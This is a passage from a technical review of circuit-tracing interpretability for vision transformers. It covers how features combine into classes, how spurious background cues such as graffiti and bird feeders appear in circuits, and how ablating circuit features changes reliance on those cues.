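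The result also depends on whether f is a logit or a probability. Suppose a network choosing between two classes gives a logit of −2 with neither part, and each part adds 3. The logit is then 1 with either part alone and 4 with both, so the interaction is zero. The corresponding probabilities are 0.12 with neither part, 0.73 with either alone and 0.98 with both, which give an interaction of −0.36. The parts now look redundant, but only because a probability can't exceed 1.

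Edge scores can't replace this test, because a gradient measures the effect of one feature while the others stay fixed. The corrected gradients in *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* split the class score into contributions from features and from bias terms, the constants that a network adds to its sums. The researchers note that the bias terms reflect interactions between features, but leave them out of their main analysis. In the invented feature, the bias is the −1 that prevents either the wheel or the container from activating the feature alone.

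Running the test on a small circuit would take little compute. Three features can be active or ablated in eight combinations, so covering every layer of an eleven-layer diagram would take at most 88 runs per image.

Some features clearly depend on a combination of parts. Han and colleagues' "Despair" feature in CLIP fires only when spilled pills and a frowning face appear together. But this feature represents a scene, and we can't tell from one example whether features for ordinary objects work the same way.

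### Apples, teapots and tabby cats

The best-known circuit traced in a ViT is for a photograph of a Granny Smith apple. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* traced it through a supervised ViT-B/16, keeping three features per layer. In layers 0 to 5, the circuit mainly contains features for green. Features for round shapes appear in layer 6 and give way to features for round fruit by layer 8. A feature that fires only for Granny Smiths appears in layer 9 and continues to the last layer, where it dominates the prediction.

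Greenness and roundness, though, are properties of the whole apple, not parts of it. Most of the circuit passes features along without combining them. The researchers measured the cosine similarity between the directions of connected features, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. In seven of the ten steps between layers, the strongest edges join the most similar features, so the residual stream probably just carries "green" or "round" forward.

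In two of the other three steps, the SAE's error node seems to play a large role. One is the step from layer 8 to layer 9, where the apple-specific feature first appears, so some of what produces that feature is in the part of the activations that the SAE failed to explain.

The researchers see a real combination in the remaining step, from layer 3 to layer 4, but their results don't show that the layer-4 feature needs both of the layer-3 features they combine. Those two features have similarities of 0.44 and 0.48 with the layer-4 feature, and together they reach 0.62. Adding two roughly perpendicular directions that are each partly aligned with a third brings the total closer to it whether or not both are needed, and another layer-3 feature reaches 0.68 alone. The results are compatible with each feature simply adding evidence.

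Other circuits from the same study do contain parts. In the teapot circuit, features for the handle and the body contribute from layer 8. In the tabby circuit, features for whiskers and a cat's eye in layer 8 feed a cat's-face feature in layer 9, and features for stripes and fur then help form the tabby feature in layer 10.

However, features for parts don't always appear before features for the whole object. The teapot circuit represents the pot's overall shape from layer 3 to layer 6, before the handle and body appear. In DINOv2's circuit for a hare, features for the body appear in layers 4 and 5, while features for small areas of the face, such as the area between the eye and nose, appear in layer 6. A network that works in this order may recognise a rough outline first and then add details.

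DINOv2 also reuses parts across classes. The same two "animal eye" features, in layers 4 and 5, appear in its circuits for the hare and for a goose. Features for the hare's snout or the goose's neck and beak appear later in each circuit. Two circuits are a small sample, but we would expect this overlap if the network built many classes from a common set of parts.

Chen and colleagues traced a school bus through CLIP ViT-B/32 with a cross-layer transcoder and found an order closer to the popular summary. Colours and textures such as "blue" and "grid" come first, followed by "wheels" and "windows", and then "working vehicle" and "school bus". (School buses are usually yellow, so "blue" may describe something else in the picture.)

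Each edge in these circuits estimates how much one feature raises another, so the circuits support the idea that features add evidence for a class. None of them tests whether the class feature needs several of those features together. The real freight-car circuit, in which wheels and a container feed the class feature along with graffiti, has the same limitation.

To measure how much of a circuit two photographs share, *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* compared circuits of 100 features per layer for pairs of images, using the Dice score

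Dice = 2|A ∩ B| / (|A| + |B|)

where A and B are the two circuits' sets of features in a layer. The researchers subtracted the overlap that random sets would have. For pairs from the same class, the overlap rises in the later layers, while for pairs from different classes it stays low. Images of a class can thus arrive at the same late features from different early ones. A part that one photograph depends on may hardly matter in another.

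### Following one concept at a time

Tracing back from a class finds only what serves that class. Kwon, Lee and Choi, in *Granular Concept Circuits* (2025), start from individual neurons instead and work forwards:

1. For a given image, choose neurons whose activation is in the top 1% across all images.
2. Set one of them to zero and measure how far each neuron in the next layer falls.
3. Link the two neurons if the fall is unusually large and enough of the images that most activate the first also strongly activate the second.
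4. Repeat from each newly linked neuron until there are no more links.

The method finds a separate circuit for each starting neuron. It found 17 circuits in the convolutional network ResNet-50 for a photograph labelled "scoreboard", including one for the sky, one for flags and one for a clock. In a ViT-B/32 given an image of a cauliflower, one circuit starts with round things such as balls, flowers and hot-air balloons and continues to turtle shells and cherry tomatoes.

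These circuits show that a network represents many things in an image besides its class. They are less suited to finding where parts combine, because step 3 requires linked neurons to share images. If only 3 of the 100 images that most activate a wheel neuron show freight cars, its overlap with a neuron that responds only to freight cars can't exceed 0.03, however strongly it drives that neuron. The method therefore favours chains that make one concept more specific, rather than links that combine different concepts.

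The method also mutes only one neuron at a time. Kwon and colleagues point out that testing every combination would give a more complete account, but the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of neurons.

### How CLIP gets from fire to "angry"

The circuits for apples and teapots are individual examples. Ding and colleagues traced thousands of icons to look for general patterns in the steps between colours and a final label. They collected 269,610 icons for 1,355 words that are abstract but easy to picture. For the main analysis, they took 1,000 from each of three groups: icons without the target word written on them, icons that consist mainly of the written word, and icons with both the word and a picture.

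They call the credit that a transcoder feature receives for the predicted word its MassFlow:

MF(s) = Σ_t [A_{s→t} / Σ_{s′} A_{s′→t}] · MF(t)

A_{s→t} is the strength of the link from feature s to feature t, and the sums include only positive links. The target word starts with a credit of 1. If "fire" contributes 3 units to "angry" and "pink" contributes 1, they receive 0.75 and 0.25 of its credit. They would receive the same shares if "angry" fired only when both were present, so MassFlow measures additive evidence and can't detect when a feature needs both inputs.

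Ding and colleagues then examined the paths from the image to the word. They labelled the features on each path as perceptual (colours, shapes and textures), object, abstract or text, and grouped similar paths automatically. Perceptual features dominate many paths from start to finish, and object features dominate others. CLIP can therefore get from colours and shapes to an abstract word without passing through object features. The boundaries between groups are soft, since no number of groups fitted the data clearly best.

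Features also don't get steadily closer in meaning to the target word along a path. On some paths the similarity rises towards the end, but on others it stays flat, peaks early, or falls in the middle and then recovers.

When an icon contains writing, CLIP also uses a separate text-recognition route. One path to the word "bang" runs from "black" and "stroke" through "cartoon" and "bright" to "font". Text features are much less dominant in DINOv2, which was trained without captions. The text route probably matters for ordinary objects too. Many school buses have "school bus" painted on them, so CLIP could recognise one from the words as well as from its wheels and windows.

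#### Do the intermediate concepts make sense?

Three people judged each of 300 links between a high-scoring concept and its target word, as well as 75 control links in which the researchers had replaced the target word with a wrong one. Among the links on which a majority agreed, 74.6% had a specific relation to the word, compared with 22.9% of the controls. The most common relation, at 45.6%, was a cue from the same thing, event or situation. In another 21.3%, the concept named the target directly or was a type of it.

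The labels are therefore far from arbitrary, but the controls changed only the word, not the concept. Because designers draw icons so that nearly everything in them relates to their meaning, concepts with little MassFlow might have passed just as often. Comparing concepts with high and low MassFlow from the same icon would show whether the circuit picks out the most relevant ones.

Ding and colleagues also tested whether CLIP had simply learned which words occur together in captions. They compared each concept's MassFlow with how strongly the concept co-occurs with the target word in the training captions. The average rank correlation was only about 0.07, and almost none of the individual correlations remained significant after correcting for the number of tests. They conclude that caption statistics can't adequately explain the circuits. But captions often leave out the colours and outlines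 that receive most of the credit, so CLIP could still have learned these links from what appears together in the pictures.

#### Disturbing the circuit and restoring the rest

In Ding and colleagues' noise test, disturbing features with only 10% of the MassFlow could cut the probability of the right word to about a quarter, while disturbing random features outside the circuit had little effect. Those random features are a weak control, since about 95% of transcoder features are inactive for any given image. A stricter control would disturb equally active features from outside the circuit.

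Another experiment resembles the interaction test but uses groups of features instead of single parts. Ding and colleagues kept the circuit's features intact and disrupted all the others with noise. This left the score for the right word close to its value when every feature was disrupted. They then restored the features outside the circuit, starting with the most active. The score reached 50% of its original value with 3% of these features restored, and 98% with 4% restored. When they kept a random set of features intact instead of the circuit, the score stayed near its minimum no matter how many of the other features they restored.

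The circuit is necessary for the prediction but leaves out much of what produces it. Neither the circuit nor the rest of the network achieves much alone, but together they achieve nearly everything, so their interaction is strongly positive. Ding and colleagues describe the extra 4% of features as a small complement to the circuit, but only about 5% of features are active for a given image, so the most active 4% probably includes most of the features the network was using.

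It is unclear how much of this applies to photographs of objects. A wheel is physically part of a freight car, whereas fire stands for anger by convention. Photographs are also more cluttered, and Ding and colleagues caution that their circuits may not fully describe how a ViT processes them. The mixture of routes is the result most likely to transfer, because the Granny Smith circuit also combines colour and shape without using features for any part of the apple.

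### Combining the circuits of two classes

Żukowska and colleagues studied composition at the level of whole circuits. If a network keeps its classes in separable circuits, joining the circuits for two classes should give a network that can tell them apart. They extracted 20 circuits from CLIP for each of the ten Imagenette classes, kept those that preserved more than 80% accuracy, and formed eight unions for each pair of classes. The unions could classify images from both classes without further training.

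They take this as a sign that the model organises its computation into separable mechanisms, but their follow-up suggests that the separation is less clean. They searched directly for circuits that distinguish two classes and found that most of the edges also appear in the circuits of both individual classes. This count is generous, because an edge counts for a class if it appears in any of that class's repeated runs. Even so, the network seems to distinguish a church from a parachute largely through connections that it uses for both, presumably by sending different information along them.

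The result also concerns only whole classes. A more direct test would extract one circuit for wheels and another for containers, then check whether their union recognises freight cars. Żukowska and colleagues mention that their method could find the circuit for a single concept if the corrupted image removed only that concept. Finding the wheel circuit, for example, would mean painting out the wheels and leaving the rest of the train.

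### What happens to the arrangement

Curves are a simple case in which arrangement must matter, because the same short lines can bend upwards or downwards depending on their positions. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* traced L3#801, a feature for the upper half of a curve. Colour-contrast features in layer 0 feed a line detector in layer 1, line detectors feed a curve detector in layer 2, and line and curve detectors together feed L3#801. InceptionV1 builds curves in much the same way, and the researchers found similar circuits in DINOv2 and CLIP, where lines at different angles combine into curves.

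A small curve can fit inside one patch, so the patch's token can record how the curve's lines are arranged. A feature for an upper curve therefore still represents an upper curve after averaging over tokens. But the wheels and container of a freight car are on different patches, so averaging removes the relation between them.

An image with a red square and a blue circle may give the same four features (red, blue, square and circle), averaged over all tokens, as an image with a blue square and a red circle. The average doesn't show which colour goes with which shape, a problem known as binding. The residual replacement model and Ding and colleagues average over tokens, and Chen and colleagues sum over them, so their circuits can't be used to test whether arrangement matters.

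Features that combine an object or part with its position could preserve some spatial information when patches are averaged. L3#509, for example, fires on the left side of an object. Its circuit contains sharp position detectors in layer 0, which feed a broader one in layer 1, along with other features and an SAE error node. In CLIP, a detector for the bottom of the image and a detector for objects feed a feature for background at the bottom. A single feature for "wheel at the bottom" would keep the wheel's position after averaging, while separate nodes for "wheel" and "bottom" would not, because they might have fired on different patches.

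#### Same or different?

Evidence that ViTs represent relations at all has to come from outside these circuits. In *Beyond the Doors of Perception*, Lepori, Tartaglini and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned ViTs to decide whether two simple objects had the same colour and shape. In a harder task, an image contained two pairs of objects, and the model had to decide whether both pairs showed the same relation. For instance, two identical squares and two identical circles would match because both pairs are "same". Models that started from CLIP or DINOv2 scored at least 97% on new images in both tasks.

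In the CLIP model, attention moved outwards in stages. In the first half of the network, an object's tokens mostly attended to one another. Attention to the other object in the pair peaked around layer 5 or 6. In the harder task, attention between the pairs came next. In the later layers, object tokens attended almost entirely to the background. Lepori and colleagues call the early layers a perceptual stage and the later ones a relational stage.

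They then tested binding directly. They searched the activations for one set of directions that held an object's colour and another that held its shape, then copied only the colour part from one image into an object in another. In the early layers, the model answered as if the object had changed colour but kept its shape. So each object's tokens held its own colour and shape, and one could be changed without the other. From layer 5 onwards, the copying no longer worked.

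In the harder task, Lepori and colleagues also found a direction for the relation itself by training a linear readout to detect whether a pair was "same" or "different". Adding the "different" direction to the tokens of two identical objects in layer 5 reliably made the model treat them as different, whatever the objects were. In deeper layers, the readout could still detect the relation, but adding the direction no longer had a reliable effect.

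These abilities depend on training. A ViT trained from scratch was right on only 76.5% of new images in the simpler task and performed at chance in the harder one. Lepori and colleagues tried two additions to the training objective for the harder task. One encouraged the model to keep colour and shape separate, and the other encouraged attention to move from within objects to between them. The first alone raised accuracy from 50.1% to 54.4%, the second alone did not raise it, and the two together raised it to 94.1%. The combined gain was 39.7 percentage points larger than the sum of the separate gains, a clear case of two stages of processing being needed together.

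ViTs can therefore learn to bind properties to objects and compare them, but this task required it, because no single object is enough to determine the answer. Lepori and colleagues also fitted every object neatly into the patch grid, and "same or different" is not a spatial relation. Training a network to label photographs may do little to teach it where wheels belong if detecting wheels and a container is enough to identify a freight car in almost every training image.

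#### Moving the parts

One could test whether the network uses the arrangement of parts by editing photographs so that the wheels sit on top of the container, with every part intact. The arrangement effect would be the class feature's activation on the original photograph minus its activation on the edited one. If activation falls sharply while the wheel and container features stay as active as before, the network uses the arrangement.

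Shuffling an image's patches is easier but harder to interpret. If a train's wheel covers four patches, shuffling breaks up the wheel as well as the train, so accuracy may fall because the wheel is lost rather than because its position changed. High accuracy after shuffling is also ambiguous, because single patches may contain enough evidence for the class, as a tabby's stripes might. Measuring the part features before and after the shuffle would help separate these explanations.

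## How do background and context cues appear in the circuits?

*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* traced a photograph of a freight car through a supervised ViT-B/16. The class feature, L10#1534, draws on features in the layer below for graffiti (L9#2371) as well as for container (L9#2729) and wheel (L9#553).

The graffiti feature, L9#2371, is in the same layer as the two part features and has the same kind of edge to the class feature, so the graph's structure doesn't show that it is spurious. To tell, someone has to look at the images that activate it, recognise the graffiti in them, and know that freight cars don't have to have graffiti.

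### A benchmark of misleading cues

The researchers already knew that graffiti was a likely cue. Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues had searched all 1,000 ImageNet classes for such cues in *Spurious Features Everywhere* (2022). They describe a feature as correlated with a class if it often appears with the object but also appears without it. The feature is spurious if the classifier uses it as evidence for the class, and harmful if it can trigger the label when the object is absent.

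For their search, they used a ResNet-50 trained to withstand small, deliberately misleading changes to its input. Editing an image to raise a class score in such a network tends to produce recognisable shapes, whereas in an ordinary network it produces noise. For each class k, they took the network's last hidden vector φ(x) and multiplied each entry by its weight for the class:

ψ_k(x) = w_k ⊙ φ(x)

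The entries of ψ_k(x) add up to the class's logit, apart from a constant. The search then had four steps:

1. Find the directions along which ψ_k varies most across the class's training images, using principal component analysis. One direction might separate hummingbirds at a feeder from hummingbirds elsewhere.
2. For each of the top 128 directions, start from a plain grey image and change it to raise that direction's contribution to the logit.
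3. Keep the ten directions whose images the network assigns to the class most confidently.
4. Show a person these images, along with the training photographs that score highest on each direction.

If the grey image turns into a bird feeder with no bird, and the network confidently classifies it as "hummingbird", the feeder is probably a harmful cue. Labelling the features for all of ImageNet took about 13 hours. After a second person checked the results, 322 spurious features remained, in 233 classes.

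Neuhaus and colleagues then looked for real photographs that contained the cue but not the object. They found 179 photographs of graffiti without a freight car that four classifiers all labelled "freight car". Test accuracy can't reveal this fault, because ImageNet's test set has few pictures of graffiti on its own. Other cues make classifiers confuse two ImageNet classes. Jets of water appear more often with fireboats than with fountains, so classifiers label many fountains "fireboat".

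The resulting benchmark, Spurious ImageNet, has 75 photographs for each of 100 classes that show the cue without the object. The score is the chance that a classifier gives a higher class probability to a real example of the class than to a cue-only photograph. A ViT-B trained only on ImageNet scored 0.850 on average, where 1 is perfect. Training first on ImageNet-21k, a larger collection with separate classes for bird feeders, flags and eucalyptus, raised the average to 0.917.

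One large convolutional network had a high score of 0.93 for "quill" but still gave that label to over 70% of the photographs of handwriting without a quill. However, the benchmark only includes photographs that at least two of four convolutional classifiers mislabelled, so the cues would mislead classifiers less often in randomly chosen pictures.

The lack of a correct label can explain only some of the classifiers' errors. ImageNet has no "graffiti" class, so a graffiti-covered wall has to get some other label. But the classifiers also label bees on a bird feeder "hummingbird", even though "bee" is an available label.

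### Seven classes, seven cues

*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* examined seven classes known to have such cues and found a feature for the expected cue in each class's circuit.

| Class | Cue | Feature |
|---|---|---|
| Hummingbird | Bird feeder | L9#1210 |
| Freight car | Graffiti | L9#2371 |
| Koala | Eucalyptus | L9#1369 |
| Fireboat | Water jet | L9#1648 |
| Hard disc | Label | L9#2867 |
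| Gondola | House or river | L9#307 |
| Racket | Tennis court or player | L9#855 |

Finding the cue in all seven cases is unlikely to be luck, because each circuit keeps only three features per layer from a dictionary of thousands. But the researchers interpreted only one image per class, chose images that contained the cue, and knew what they were looking for. The result doesn't show how often someone without that knowledge would spot the cue, or how often they would suspect a harmless feature. A stricter test would include classes with no known cue and hide the list of known cues from the people interpreting the circuits.

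Two of the cues, graffiti and the hard disc's label, are on the object, while the other five are in its surroundings. Vi-CD would tend to miss those five because it leaves the background unchanged when it removes the object. The label is arguably a part, since most hard discs have one, and its influence may come partly from the writing on it.

The name "graffiti" also needs checking. If most of ImageNet's graffiti is on freight cars, a feature for graffiti and a feature for graffiti-covered freight cars would have similar top images. The graffiti feature would be a spurious cue, while the freight car feature would be closer to a class feature. Running the ViT on the graffiti photographs in Spurious ImageNet would distinguish them, because only the graffiti feature should fire strongly on a graffiti-covered wall.

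### Backgrounds in the early layers

Background features also appear in circuits that the researchers didn't choose for spurious cues. In CLIP, the circuits for a tennis ball, a wall clock and an oscilloscope all contain background features in the first two or three layers. The clock and oscilloscope circuits share one of these features, L1#236. In the supervised ViT, layers 2 and 3 of the circuit for a switch include features for the areas beside, above and below the switch.

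These features probably play a different role from the eucalyptus feature. A background feature that clocks and oscilloscopes share can't help much to tell them apart. It may help the network separate the object from its surroundings, or it may be weak evidence for indoor objects in general. The circuits don't show which, because an edge score measures how much a feature raises the class score, whatever the reason. Replacing the plain wall behind a clock with an equally plain surface of a different colour would help test this. If the network only needs the contrast with the object, the clock's score should hardly change.

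### Finding cues without a list

Chen and colleagues propose to find spurious cues automatically from the weights of a cross-layer transcoder. For a given class, they first find the feature with the most influence on the logit. They then collect images of the class from ImageNet and two other datasets, LVIS and Visual Genome, and count how often each earlier feature is active together with that class feature. Comparing this count with the weight between the two features gives three groups:

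- **Causal:** high weight and frequent co-activation
- **Non-discriminative:** low weight and frequent co-activation
- **Spurious:** high weight and rare co-activation

Chen and colleagues show results for two classes in a supervised ViT-B/16. Their method flags graffiti as a cue for "freight car" and the bird feeder as a cue for "hummingbird", which matches what Neuhaus and colleagues found.

Chen and colleagues' definition of spurious cues as features that rarely co-occur with the class seems to contradict the usual one. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* describes spurious cues as features that frequently co-occur with the class without being causally related to it. Chen and colleagues mean rarely "in the unbiased environment", which is why they combine three datasets, but one of these is ImageNet, the source of the bias.

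Much of the conflict disappears once we separate how often hummingbird images contain a feeder from how often images with a feeder show a hummingbird. Neuhaus and colleagues found a bird feeder clearly visible in only 15% of the hummingbird training images and partly visible in another 15%, but these feeders appear with no other class in the training set. The second frequency makes the feeder a very useful cue during training, and it is compatible with the rare co-activation that Chen and colleagues look for.

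Their rule can still go wrong in both directions, as these invented figures for "freight car" show.

| Feature | Weight | Share of freight-car images | Group under the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wheel | High | 95% | Causal |
| Rails | High | 90% | Causal |
| Graffiti | High | 20% | Spurious |
| Tank-shaped body | High | 10% | Spurious |
| Sky | Low | 80% | Non-discriminative |

The rails aren't part of the freight car, but they count as causal because they are in nearly every picture. The tank-shaped body counts as spurious because few freight cars have one, even though it is a real part of those that do. The spurious cues that the rule misses may be the worst. In ImageNet's pictures of hockey pucks, the puck is often too small to see, and Neuhaus and colleagues concluded that one network had learned only the players and the rink. Features for hockey players would be active in almost all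 of these images, so they would count as causal.

#### Which weight?

The result also depends on which weight the method uses. Chen and colleagues use the term "global weight" both for the raw weight between two features and for that weight multiplied by how often the two are active together. They describe the search in terms of the global circuit's edge weights, which they define as the reweighted ones.

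If so, the method searches for features that rarely co-activate with the class feature, but uses a score that is lower for those features. Suppose the graffiti feature is active in 20% of the images where the class feature fires, and the wheel feature in 95%. Graffiti would then need nearly five times the wheel's raw weight to get the same reweighted score. The search could still find very strong cues like graffiti, but it would tend to miss moderate ones.

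Using raw weights would avoid this but bring back interference. In the earlier invented example, "piano keys" had a raw weight of 0.9 to the freight-car feature and was almost never active with it. A search for high raw weights and rare co-activation would therefore rank piano keys above graffiti.

Either way, the search is only partly automatic. It produces a list of feature numbers, and a person still has to look at images to learn that one of them stands for graffiti. Two successes on cues that were already known are also weak evidence about its error rate. A much larger test could use the 322 features that Neuhaus and colleagues identified, and count how many the method finds and how many of its other suggestions fail on photographs that show only the cue.

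### Waterbirds

In natural photographs, it is hard to separate a cue from everything else that varies with it. Many studies, including Yeo and colleagues' search for background heads, therefore use the Waterbirds dataset. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built it by pasting birds onto backgrounds so that the background misleads. The task is to classify each bird as a waterbird, such as a gull or a mallard, or a landbird. The water backgrounds are oceans and lakes, and the land backgrounds are bamboo and broadleaf forests.

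In the training set, 95% of the birds of each type appear on the matching background. The validation and test sets split each type evenly between the two backgrounds. *SwordBench* (2026), a benchmark that still uses the dataset, lists the group sizes.

| Group | Training images | Test images |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 2,255 |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 2,255 |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 642 |
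| Waterbird on land | 56 | 642 |

A classifier that used only the background would be right on 95% of the training images but only half of the test images, and it would misclassify every waterbird on land. Real classifiers do better but have the same weakness. Sagawa and colleagues' ResNet-50 classified every training image correctly, including the 56 waterbirds on land. On test images, its average accuracy was 97.3%, with groups weighted by their share of the training set, but its accuracy on the worst group was only 60.0%.

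Chen and colleagues use the Waterbirds dataset to pick out the background features in CLIP's circuits. They trace one circuit from training images with water backgrounds and another from those with land backgrounds. They assume that features in both circuits identify the bird, and that features in only one come from the background.

The uneven groups make this assumption risky. About 85% of the training images with water show waterbirds, and 98% of those with land show landbirds. A feature for webbed feet could therefore appear only in the water circuit, and the method would class it as background. *SwordBench* avoids the same problem when it looks for a "land" direction in a network's activations by comparing landbirds on land with landbirds on water, which keeps the type of bird the same. Tracing circuits from balanced groups would also separate bird features from background features more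 cleanly, though the training set has only 56 images of waterbirds on land.

### Measuring reliance without a circuit

A simpler approach is to remove parts of an image and see which ones the prediction depends on. Kang, Anzaku and colleagues (2025), in *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*, do this by deleting one patch token at a time from the input. A ViT can process a shorter list of tokens, so they don't need to paint over the patch with grey, which the network might react to. The influence of token k is the fall in the probability of the correct class:

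Δ_k = ŷ − ŷ_{−k}

The 196 values form a heat map. Kang and colleagues use ImageNet's bounding boxes, the rectangles annotators drew around objects, to compare the tokens outside the box with those inside. The Average Token Spuriosity Index (A-TSI) is the average influence outside the box divided by the average inside. The maximum version, M-TSI, uses the largest influence in each region instead of the average. A value above 1 means the prediction depends more on what is outside the box.

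Suppose the most influential patch of rails lowers the probability by 0.06 and the most influential patch of wheel lowers it by 0.04. M-TSI is then 0.06/0.04 = 1.5. The average effect outside the box may be much smaller, because most patches there show only sky or gravel. If the average is 0.005 outside and 0.02 inside, A-TSI is 0.005/0.02 = 0.25. M-TSI is better at finding a cue that covers only a few patches, such as a watermark. Kang and colleagues found several images in which a watermark was the strongest influence.

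Three ViT-B/16 models were tested on about 26,000 validation images that all three classified correctly. The average M-TSI was 0.64 for the supervised model, 0.35 for DINO and 0.68 for the masked autoencoder. Training therefore affects how much a ViT relies on the area outside the box, even when the architecture and images are the same. M-TSI also varied widely between images, with standard deviations about as large as the averages or larger.

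Space bar, puck and ping-pong ball had the highest M-TSI in all three models, with scores of 4.99, 3.84 and 3.35 in the supervised ViT. The puck result agrees with what Neuhaus and colleagues found by a different method. Kang and colleagues also noticed that in many sports classes, the models focus on the person instead of the ball.

High scores can have other causes. Some boxes in the "rapeseed" class cover a few plants and others the whole field, so the influence "outside the object" may come from more rapeseed. Small objects also leave more patches outside the box, and the maximum of a larger set tends to be higher by chance. The index can also miss a cue that covers a large area, such as a long stretch of rails, because deleting one patch may change little when its neighbours provide the same evidence.

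#### What a circuit adds

The index fails on graffiti because graffiti is inside the box. If a graffiti patch on the car lowered the probability by 0.10 in the example above, M-TSI would fall from 1.5 to 0.6, and the image would look less suspicious because the model relied on a spurious cue. The heat map would show a bright patch on the side of the car, but a viewer couldn't tell whether the network was responding to the paint or the metal wall under it. The circuit has separate features for graffiti and container, even when both fire on the same patch.

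A circuit also identifies something inside the network that researchers can change, which a heat map doesn't. But the heat map measures the effect of removing information from the original model, without an SAE, gradient approximation or feature labels. It also shows where the evidence is, which a circuit averaged over tokens can't. Since Kang and colleagues could apply it to tens of thousands of images, researchers could use it to choose which images are worth tracing.

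### When is context legitimate?

Both methods can show that a prediction depends on the rails, but not whether it should. *Context in object detection* (2025), a review of the field, points out that the surroundings can help to identify a partly hidden object. But they can also mislead. *Contextual inference from single objects in Vision-Language models* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which models recognised objects less well in unexpected scenes and reported absent objects that the scene suggested.

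Researchers don't agree on what makes a cue spurious. *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (2024) examined 287 papers and found four main reasons for objecting to a correlation. The most common, in 44% of the papers, was that it doesn't hold for new data. Another 36% objected that it is irrelevant to the task, 28% that it causes harm, and 18% that a person wouldn't use it. (Some papers gave more than one reason.)

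These reasons can lead to different conclusions about the same cue. Graffiti is irrelevant to what a freight car is, but in a rail yard where most cars have it, it may predict the class very well. Even the Waterbirds background is spurious only because Sagawa and colleagues made it so in the test set, since outside the dataset a lake is good evidence for a duck. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (2024) similarly warns that benchmarks may rely on ideas of spuriousness that don't suit every use.

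Answering the question therefore requires a stated use and a test that varies the object and the cue separately. Three kinds of photograph would cover most of that test.

| Photograph | If the cue is useful context | If the model relies on it too much |
|---|---|---|
| Clear freight car, no cue | Still recognised | Often missed |
| Blurred freight car, with cue | Recognised more often than without it | Recognised more often than without it |
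| Cue, no freight car | Some other label | "Freight car" |

The blurred car can't distinguish between the two cases, because the cue helps in both. Spurious ImageNet covers the last row. *ContextShift* (2026) comes close to the first row for object detectors, which locate objects as well as naming them. It changes the relation between an object and its context while preserving the object's identity, then checks whether the detector fails to propose the object or proposes it with less confidence.

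One could use a circuit to make a similar distinction inside a ViT. Suppose the ViT stops labelling a freight car correctly when someone replaces the rails with grass. If the wheel and container features stay as active as before, the network still detects the parts but also relies on the rails to choose the label. If those features weaken too, the network was also using the rails to detect the parts, and weakening the link between "rails" and "freight car" would not be enough to fix the error.

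## Does editing a circuit remove reliance on a cue?

If one feature makes a ViT label graffiti-covered walls "freight car", ablating that feature should stop the mistake without affecting real freight cars. Such an edit both repairs the model and tests the circuit, because ablating the wrong feature will do nothing or damage something else. *Interpretable and Testable Vision* (2025) compares edits like this to geneticists' knockout experiments, which switch off a gene to find out what it does.

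### One feature in each of seven classes

*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* ablated the cue feature, such as L9#2371 for graffiti, from each of its seven circuits. It then measured the Spurious ImageNet score, averaged over the classes. This score is an AUC, the chance that a real example outscores a cue-only photograph.

| Model | ImageNet accuracy | Mean AUC |
|---|---|---|
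| Original ViT | 0.849 | 0.854 |
| Cue features ablated | 0.848 | 0.904 |
| SpuFix | 0.848 | 0.917 |

SpuFix is a repair that Neuhaus and colleagues proposed along with their benchmark. It analyses all the training images of a class to find and suppress harmful cues, whereas each ablated feature came from the circuit of a single photograph. The ablations still achieved about four-fifths of SpuFix's gain. However, the researchers knew which cues to look for because Neuhaus and colleagues had already searched the whole training set. (They call SpuFix an "upper bound", but another method could score higher.)

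The invented freight-car feature shows how an ablation can raise the AUC. An unpainted freight car with a wheel activation of 2 and a container activation of 1.5 scores 1.0 + 1.2 − 1 = 1.2. A wall with a graffiti activation of 6 and the wheel feature at its median scores 0.05 + 2.4 − 1 = 1.45, which is higher than the train. Ablating graffiti lowers the wall's score to 0 and leaves the unpainted train's at 1.2. But it also lowers the painted train's score from 2.6 to 1.2, and the model might then predict another class for it.

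The accuracy figures are a weak check on that risk. ImageNet's validation set has 50 photographs per class, so the seven classes make up 350 of its 50,000. A fall of 0.001 in accuracy means about 50 fewer photographs classified correctly. If all 50 were in the seven classes, accuracy on those classes would have fallen by about 14 percentage points. Measuring accuracy on the seven classes alone would show whether this happened.

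The higher AUC helps show what the features represent. A feature for graffiti-covered freight cars, rather than graffiti in general, would not fire on a graffiti-covered wall, so ablating it could not lower the wall's freight-car score. At least some of the seven features must therefore fire when the object is absent, but an average over seven classes can't show whether L9#2371 is one of them.

### Removing the background from Waterbirds

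Chen and colleagues tried a larger edit on CLIP ViT-B/32, using a linear layer trained to distinguish waterbirds from landbirds. They took their water and land circuits and ablated every feature that appears in only one of the two:

ablated features = (C_water ∪ C_land) \ (C_water ∩ C_land)

Suppose the water circuit contains "beak", "wing" and "waves", and the land circuit contains "beak", "wing" and "bamboo". The rule keeps "beak" and "wing" and sets "waves" and "bamboo" to their mean activations.

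The table gives accuracy on the two groups that Chen and colleagues report.

| Edit | Landbirds on land | Waterbirds on land |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.98 | 0.48 |
| SpLiCE | 0.97 | 0.60 |
| SAE | 0.99 | 0.53 |
| BatchTopK SAE | 0.97 | 0.56 |
| Random features | 1.00 | 0.22 |
| Cross-layer transcoder circuits | 0.95 | 0.71 |

SpLiCE rewrites CLIP's final image vector as a short list of concepts, and a person then deletes those that describe land, such as "bamboo" and "forest". The two SAE edits apply Chen and colleagues' rule to SAE features. The random edit ablates as many features as the circuit edit, chosen at random from the highly active ones.

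Chen and colleagues describe their improvement as 23%, meaning 23 percentage points. Relative to the starting accuracy of 0.48, it is an increase of 48%.

Their rule selects the features automatically, but only after someone has sorted the images by background. The Waterbirds dataset comes with background labels. To use the rule on freight cars, someone would first have to separate the photographs with graffiti from those without.

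The rule can misclassify features such as webbed feet as background, and it can also remove features that both types of bird share. When Chen and colleagues prune the circuits, they might narrowly keep a feature for eyes in one circuit and narrowly drop it from the other. The rule would then ablate that feature even though the network uses it on both backgrounds.

#### The two missing groups

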